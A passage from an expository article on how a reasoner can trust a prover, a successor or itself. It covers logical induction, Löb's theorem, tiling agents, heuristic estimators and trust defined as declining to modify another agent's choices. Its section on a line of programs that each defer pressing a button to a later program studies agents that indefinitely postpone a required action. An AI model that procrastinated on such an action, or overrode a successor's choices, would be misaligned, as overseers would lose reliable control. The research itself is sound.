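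The second complication is that the display is an observation, while M's market so far deals only with what follows from PA. An unusually powerful prover may display theorems that no efficient program could have listed. M's traders would then need the display as input. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that a logical inductor could also take in observations, such as webcam images, but leave the details to later work.

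M's confidence in consistency also extends to stronger theories. If ZFC is consistent, M's probability that ZFC has no contradiction of length up to f(n) approaches 1. A program that trusted every theory until someone found a contradiction would do as well, but a logical inductor also learns to distrust inconsistent theories. Given an efficiently computable list of them, its probability that the nth theory is inconsistent approaches 1, even if the shortest contradictions are very long.

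### "PA proves 0 = 1"

Without a limit on length, trust fails in much the same place as before. Let I be the sentence "PA proves 0 = 1". It is false, but by Gödel's second theorem PA cannot refute it. Then:

- P∞(I) is above 0. Suppose the price of I approached 0. A trader could buy one share for less than 1/2, another for less than 1/4, another for less than 1/8, and so on, and never spend more than a dollar in total. The search never refutes I, so it always remains possible that every share is worth a dollar. The trader would exploit the market.
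- P∞(0 = 1) is 0, because PA refutes 0 = 1. So P∞(0 = 1 and I) is 0 too.
- Therefore P∞(0 = 1 | I) = P∞(0 = 1 and I) / P∞(I) = 0.

So even after unlimited thought, if M supposed that PA proves 0 = 1, it would give 0 = 1 a probability of 0. M therefore does not accept in general that a sentence is likely to be true given that PA proves it.

Löb's theorem extends this to every sentence φ that PA does not prove, because PA then does not prove "if Prov(φ), then φ" either. By the same trading argument, "Prov(φ) and not φ" keeps a positive probability in the limit, so P∞(φ | Prov(φ)) is below 1.

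M can be unsure about I and still be confident in bounded consistency. For each N, the limiting probability that 0 = 1 has a proof with at most N symbols is 0. All the probability of I therefore comes from structures in which one of the extra elements codes the "proof". Garrabrant and colleagues also show that a logical inductor remains one if we condition its prices on a further sentence and add that sentence to its theory. Conditioning M's prices on I, which M never rules out, therefore gives a logical inductor over PA⁺.

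This doubt also limits what M can learn from a stronger prover. ZFC proves that PA is consistent, and M can verify the proof, but M's limiting probability for Con(PA) is still below 1 because Con(PA) is the negation of I. M trusts ZFC to avoid contradictions up to any computable length, but it doesn't fully accept what ZFC proves about arithmetic.

M can also become confident of each instance and still not be confident of the general statement. Let A(n) again be "the Goodstein sequence that starts from n reaches 0". M's probability for A(n) on day n approaches 1. But PA does not prove "for every n, A(n)", so the limiting probability of the general statement is below 1, and nothing guarantees that it is even high. Some gap of this kind is unavoidable because, according to Garrabrant and colleagues, no computable method can both have coherent limits and become certain of every universal sentence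 whose instances are all true.

### Trusting a peer instead of a later self

The self-trust theorem is about a single market. Its proof relies on a trader who buys from the reasoner today and sells to the same reasoner later. If the prover has its own probabilities Qₙ, M's traders can't sell to M at the prover's prices, so the proof does not apply.

Knowing that the prover is also a logical inductor over PA doesn't help M much. The two machines will eventually agree about every sentence that PA settles, but they need not agree about the others, such as I. The logical induction criterion also allows prices to be unreliable on any finite number of days. If we set all of a logical inductor's prices on day 23 to 0, the altered sequence of prices still meets the criterion. So M can't infer from the criterion that today's report is reliable.

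M can still come to defer to the prover, under assumptions about the prover's reports. Another theorem in *Logical Induction* implies that Pₙ(φₙ) approaches Qₙ(φₙ) if all of the following hold:

- The sentences φₙ form an efficient sequence, and PA eventually proves or refutes each of them.
- M's traders can calculate Qₙ(φₙ) in time to use it on day n.
- No efficient method, even one that uses M's own prices, can pick out an endless series of reports that are too high or too low on average.

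For example, suppose the prover often displays 0.9 for a sentence, and nine in ten of those sentences turn out to be true. Suppose this also holds among the sentences about primes, the long sentences, the ones that M doubted, and every other group that M could quickly pick out. Then M's own probabilities for these sentences approach 0.9.

The third assumption is about the prover's track record, so M doesn't have to consider which axioms the prover uses. The assumption is demanding, and M can't verify it from finitely many reports. A prover with a smaller computing budget than M's probably won't satisfy it, because M will notice mistakes that the prover misses. M should then correct the reports, much as Briggs recommends for the magician who sometimes guesses. A prover with a much larger budget may satisfy the third assumption but not the second, since M can't calculate its probabilities and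 has to read them off the display. If the prover has made observations that M hasn't, M needs the display for the same reason.

The track record also gives M no evidence about sentences that PA neither proves nor refutes. For example, two provers could have equally good records on the sentences PA does decide and disagree forever about Con(PA).

### Successors and the button

Self-trust may not be enough for a builder to approve a successor that reasons as the builder does. A logical inductor only assigns probabilities, and choosing actions brings back an old problem.

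Take an endless line of programs that can all consult the same logical inductor over PA, and let E(n) again be "some program after program n presses the button". Program n waits if Pₙ(E(n)) is at least 0.99, and otherwise it presses. Then only finitely many programs ever press:

- Suppose infinitely many programs press. Then every E(n) is true, and PA can prove it by running the later programs until one of them presses.
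- The sentences E(n) are then an efficient sequence of theorems, so Pₙ(E(n)) approaches 1.
- From some day on, Pₙ(E(n)) is therefore at least 0.99 and every program waits. So only finitely many press, which is a contradiction.

If the line starts late enough, nobody ever presses the button, although each program is at least 99% sure that a later one will. Adding a deadline to the goal avoids this. For any computable function f, the probability on day n that someone will press the button between steps n and f(n) approaches 0, because a finite check refutes each claim that someone will. A program with such a deadline would eventually stop relying on later programs to press the button.

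An agent "tiles" if it approves successors similar to itself, which approve similar successors in turn. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* lists two attempts from 2018 to achieve this with probabilities, both by the pseudonymous writer Diffractor.

In the attempt from June, an agent uses a logical inductor to estimate expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The agent compares making all its own choices with letting another algorithm choose for a while. Because the utility function is continuous, actions in the distant future make very little difference. As time passes, the two options come to have nearly the same expected utility, however badly the other algorithm chooses. A theorem that the agent's own choices are at least as good, apart from a shrinking error, is therefore trivial.

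Rescaling the utilities can keep late actions important, but it also magnifies the errors in the agent's expectations, and no theorem guarantees that these errors shrink faster than the stakes. The other algorithm's actions may also be too hard to compute. The traders then can't find the sentence they need to bet on, so nothing corrects the agent's expectations about that algorithm.

In August, *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* set out conditions under which an agent that maximises expected utility would tile in any environment. A logical inductor meets some of these conditions, but only in the limit. Diffractor warned that the proof might have serious problems.

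In *Understanding Trust*, Demski returns to Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem fails for probabilities, and hopes that it will make much simpler tiling results possible. Demski calls the results so far mathematical sketches and thinks such theorems are a long way from yielding practical advice.

### What the theorems imply about one report

All these guarantees describe what happens as n grows. They imply that if M faced an endless series of suitable reports, its probabilities would eventually be about right. If M has to decide today whether to act on a single display, the theorems don't show whether it has reached that stage.

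No computable function gives, for each theorem φ and each margin of error, a day after which the probability of φ stays within that margin of 1. If one did, we could write a program that decides which sentences are theorems of PA, and no such program exists. Given a sentence, the program would search for a proof and, at the same time, for a day after the function's deadline for some margin on which the probability was still too low. One of the two searches would have to succeed, because a sentence that PA does not prove has a limiting probability below 1.

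The algorithm is also far too slow to use. Garrabrant and colleagues present it as an ideal that practical methods might approximate. They suggest choosing a narrow subject and a limited set of fast traders, and using standard numerical methods to find roughly stable prices. They note that it would take experiments to find out whether such a program would learn to respect logical patterns.

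## Heuristic estimates and expected utility: trust without a soundness proof

A logical inductor learns to trust a prover from a long series of reports. With only one report, M might do better to weigh the arguments for A, including those that aren't proofs. It might also consider only whether it would gain by interfering with the prover, without judging A itself. Neither approach requires M to prove "if Prov(A), then A".

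### Estimates that arguments can revise

Mathematicians often estimate quantities they cannot calculate. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If whether x is prime and whether x + 2 is prime were independent, there should be about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes x and x + 2 up to N. This estimate can be corrected. For example, if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which makes it more likely to be prime. Together, the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%. Corrections can also be drastic. By the same reasoning, there should be infinitely many pairs of primes x and x + 1, but one of the two numbers is always even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair.

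In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu look for a program that could reason like this in general. A heuristic estimator would take a quantity Y and a set S of arguments, and return a best guess of Y, written Est(Y | S). For a sentence, Y is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, so the guess is a probability. Unlike a proof checker, which needs a complete proof before it can confirm a sentence, an estimator always gives an estimate, which it may later revise.

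They list six properties that a good estimator should have. For instance, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates of the terms, and repeating an argument should not change the estimate. If the arguments include a proof that Y is at least 0, it should never estimate Y below 0, whatever the other arguments are.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu knew of no estimator with all six properties. Their candidate keeps track of the correlations identified in the arguments it is given and assumes the rest are 0. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, X and Y have correlation 0.9, and so do Y and Z. If nobody has calculated the correlation between X and Z, the candidate estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as −1.2, although a square cannot be negative. Guessing 0.81 for the missing correlation would raise the estimate to 0.42, but they knew no efficient way to make such guesses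 in harder cases.

### Learning that a good argument exists

Suppose an estimator receives an argument that a good argument for some claim exists, but not the good argument itself. M is in this position in front of the display. Christiano, Neyman and Xu suggest that an estimator that trusts itself should raise its estimate even without an explicit rule for this case, and that one could add such a rule.

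They think that Löb's theorem need not apply to such a rule. The existence of a good argument would be a reason to believe the claim, but the estimator need not give high probability to the sentence "if a good argument for the claim exists, then the claim is true", and Löb's theorem needs such a conditional as a premise. For instance, an estimator could count evidence for Prov(0 = 1) as a reason to believe 0 = 1, but give more weight to the refutation of 0 = 1.

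This is plausible, but the rule is only a suggestion, and they add that nobody can investigate it properly without a clearer picture of how an estimator would work. Harrison's argument against a reflection rule that covers its own use points to one possible difficulty. If arguments may use the new rule, an argument that φ has a good argument is a good argument for φ. If good arguments also met D1, D2 and D3, then by Löb's theorem every sentence would have a good argument. This would be consistent, since other arguments can outweigh a good one, but M would learn nothing from the fact that a good argument exists. D2 may well fail, though, because doubts add up when one combines uncertain arguments.

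The rule might even support believing that a theory is consistent. At first, an estimator might give Con(ZFC) probability 0, because each of infinitely many possible proofs seems to have some chance of ending in a contradiction. But ZFC proves that it can prove each finite set of its axioms consistent. The new rule could then lead to the conclusion that each finite set is almost surely consistent, then that all of them are, and therefore that ZFC is.

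However, by Feferman's argument, even an inconsistent theory proves that, for every n, it has a proof that n does not code a contradiction. The rule would therefore support the consistency of whatever theory the estimator started with. This seems to express the estimator's existing trust in the theory without adding evidence that the theory is consistent.

Arguments that fall short of proof can also mislead if they are chosen selectively. Suppose a quantity is the sum of a thousand terms, half of them 1 and half −1, and the estimator first estimates each term as 0. Someone who calculates only the positive terms can raise the estimate to 500, although every calculation is correct and the true sum is 0. If the display read "there is a good argument for A", M would need to know whether the prover had also looked for arguments against A, which doesn't matter when the display reads "proved: A".

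### Errors that the estimator cannot predict

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, propose that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Without any arguments, each digit counts as 4.5, so the estimate is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises it to 90.5, and proofs for all twenty digits bring it to the true value, 78. Before the estimator takes the first proof into account, its best guess about its next estimate should be 90. In general, if S contains every argument in S′, then

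Est(Est(Y | S) | S′) = Est(Y | S′).

This property, called iterated estimation, resembles van Fraassen's rule about one's future opinion. On its own it is too weak to express trust, because a reasoner can satisfy it while giving φ a probability of 0.5 and being certain that it will later believe the opposite of the truth about φ.

This reasoner violates a further property, error orthogonality, which requires the error in an estimate to be uncorrelated with every estimate based on the same arguments or fewer. If φ is true, the reasoner's later estimate is 0 and the error is 1. If φ is false, the estimate is 1 and the error is −1. The product of estimate and error is therefore 0 or −1, and it averages −0.5 instead of the required 0.

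M can work out in advance that reading the proof of A would make its estimate 1, by respect for proofs. Iterated estimation would imply that M's estimate should be 1 already if it applied here, but its equation is about a particular set S, and M cannot write down the set that contains the prover's proof. One could extend the property to descriptions such as "the shortest proof of A", but this would be safe only for some theories. For example, PA⁺ proves that 0 = 1 has a proof, so an estimator that accepted PA⁺ would have to give 0 = 1 an estimate of 1, while respect for proofs would require 0.

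An estimator could also satisfy the equation by a trick. Whenever it is asked to estimate Est(Y | S), it could calculate Est(Y | S′) and return that. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a proof checker that gives special treatment to sentences of the form "if the checker accepts n as a proof of A, then A". Every such sentence has a proof, but the checker should verify that proof like any other. They leave open whether the trick is compatible with the other properties.

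Christiano and colleagues therefore also tried requiring the estimator's errors to average out over a specified collection of problems, which does not require the estimator to assess itself. Linear regression can in principle merge several estimates into one that meets this requirement. But even for a fairly simple family of problems, calculating how two estimates are correlated can be at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. They found an algorithm that merges the estimates approximately, but it can become very slow when some estimates are nearly duplicates.

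Regression can also give absurd answers. To calculate the permanent of a square matrix, one chooses one entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiplies them, and adds up the products for all such choices. If no entry is negative, the permanent can't be negative either. But for a 3 × 3 matrix with a single 1 and eight zeros, merging three natural estimates by regression gives a negative number. Christiano and colleagues concluded that this approach was unlikely to succeed.

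A heuristic estimator would output a probability for A itself, so M would know how strongly to believe A. In 2024, however, such an estimator was still hypothetical.

### Trust as leaving another's choices alone

Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport (2025) say that one agent trusts another if the first, given the opportunity, would not prefer to modify the second's choices. Their theorems are about agents that maximise expected utility.

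In their setting, an agent may face various observations, each with its own set of possible actions. A policy assigns an action to every observation. Some actions modify the agent by forcing it to take particular actions at other observations. Each of these has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unmodified. For example, a robot might only pretend to rewire itself with a soldering iron.

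The agents use updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. A UDT agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before making any observations. Suppose a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. It asks the agent for $10 on heads, and on tails it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that has already seen heads can only lose by paying, but a UDT agent pays anyway because a policy of paying gains $45 on average. Since a UDT agent already follows the policy it would have committed to, it seems to have no need to modify itself to bind its future choices.

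Dai's later version, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole policy at once. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport assume that the world is fair, meaning that expected utility depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. Any policy that includes self-modification can then be replaced by an equally good one that uses the harmless twins and voluntarily takes the actions the modification would have forced. So UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself.

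They find this unsatisfying because every choice comes from a single calculation, so making one choice never requires trusting another. A realistic agent has to do some new thinking when it reaches a situation, and it can't predict all the results in advance.

UDT 1.0, Dai's original version, chooses each action separately, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it is 80% sure that its other choice is red, then pressing red has an expected value of $4 and pressing green $2, so it presses red. Such an agent would have a reason to modify itself to use UDT 1.1.

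The theorem for UDT 1.0 therefore adds a coordination assumption, which says that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each of its actions, judged separately, is at least as good as the agent's own action. The button example violates this, because always pressing green is the better policy but green looks worse as a single action. In the proof, replacing the agent's self-modifications with their harmless twins and the forced actions gives an equally good policy. By coordination, each action in that policy is at least as good as the agent's own, so the agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action.

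Demski, Hsia and Rapoport object to their own result because the agent's trust in itself comes from a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent believes its decisions are good. Nothing about how the agent makes decisions explains this trust.

### Faith in a choice not yet made

Their third theorem tries to supply the explanation. It considers only modifications that force one ordinary action at one other observation. Suppose an agent makes one choice in the morning and another in the evening, and could use the morning choice to force the evening one. It can reason as follows:

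- Forcing a certain evening action is worth the same as using the harmless twin in the morning, given that I would take that evening action anyway. This is a more detailed fairness assumption.
- That is worth no more than the best pair of a morning action without self-modification and an evening action.
- Suppose I know only that my evening action will be the one from the best pair, without knowing which action that is. With a suitable morning action, I still expect at least the value of the best pair. This is "faith in joint argmax", where argmax means the option with the highest value.
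- The evening action from the best pair is also the one that looks best when judged separately. This is a weaker coordination assumption.
- I know that I will choose whatever looks best in the evening, so I can expect this value without forcing anything.

The agent can now justify leaving its evening choice alone by how it will make that choice, without predicting the result. This improves on the previous theorem, but faith in joint argmax is a strong assumption. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The assumption also permits overestimates, so an overconfident agent can satisfy it.

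The agent must also assign probabilities to statements about its own expectations. The 2013 system's probabilities are not computable. A logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, which is a problem for a decision theory that evaluates actions using the agent's earliest beliefs. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport only conjecture that extra conditions on logical induction would lead to a more realistic theorem.

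### Allowing for mistakes

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* is an unsigned, undated online note that must be later than September 2025, because it cites a manuscript from that month. It weakens the assumption by letting the value that the agent expects from its unknown evening choice fall short of the best pair's value by up to ε. The agent may then prefer a self-modifying action, but by no more than ε. The bound is still ε because the proof uses faith in joint argmax only once and the later steps do not enlarge the error.

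The note then argues that the error shrinks with experience. It uses a type of learner from Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) that tests hypotheses about which actions to take and what rewards they will bring. Under suitable conditions, the average gap between the best possible value and the value of the learner's choices approaches 0. An agent can choose well without expecting to, so the note adds conditions that keep the agent's estimates close to the true values. The full result also requires either assumptions about how the choices at different observations are related or an agent that keeps trying every combination of actions.

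Even then, only the average error approaches 0. An agent that made an error of size 1 on days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on would make only six errors in the first million days, and its average error would approach 0. But on any day with an error, it might strictly prefer to modify itself.

### Should M leave the prover alone?

The theorems are about a single agent, whose choices all use the same probabilities and utilities. The definition of trust also covers two separate agents. Under this definition, M trusts the prover if M would not prefer to change what the prover displays.

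This doesn't tell M whether A is true. Suppose that by acting, M gains 1 if A is true and loses 99 if A is false. M should act only if its probability for A, given the display, is above 0.99. The theorems take such probabilities as given. If M's probability is 0.6, it should not act, but it may still trust the prover in this sense, because it may know of no change to the display that would help. An agent that didn't care what happened would trust every prover, including one that displayed sentences at random.

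The definition suits a builder better, since a builder does have to decide whether to leave its successor's choices alone. But a builder may also prefer to leave them alone because it overestimates how well its successor will choose, so the builder still needs some other reason to think its expectations are accurate.
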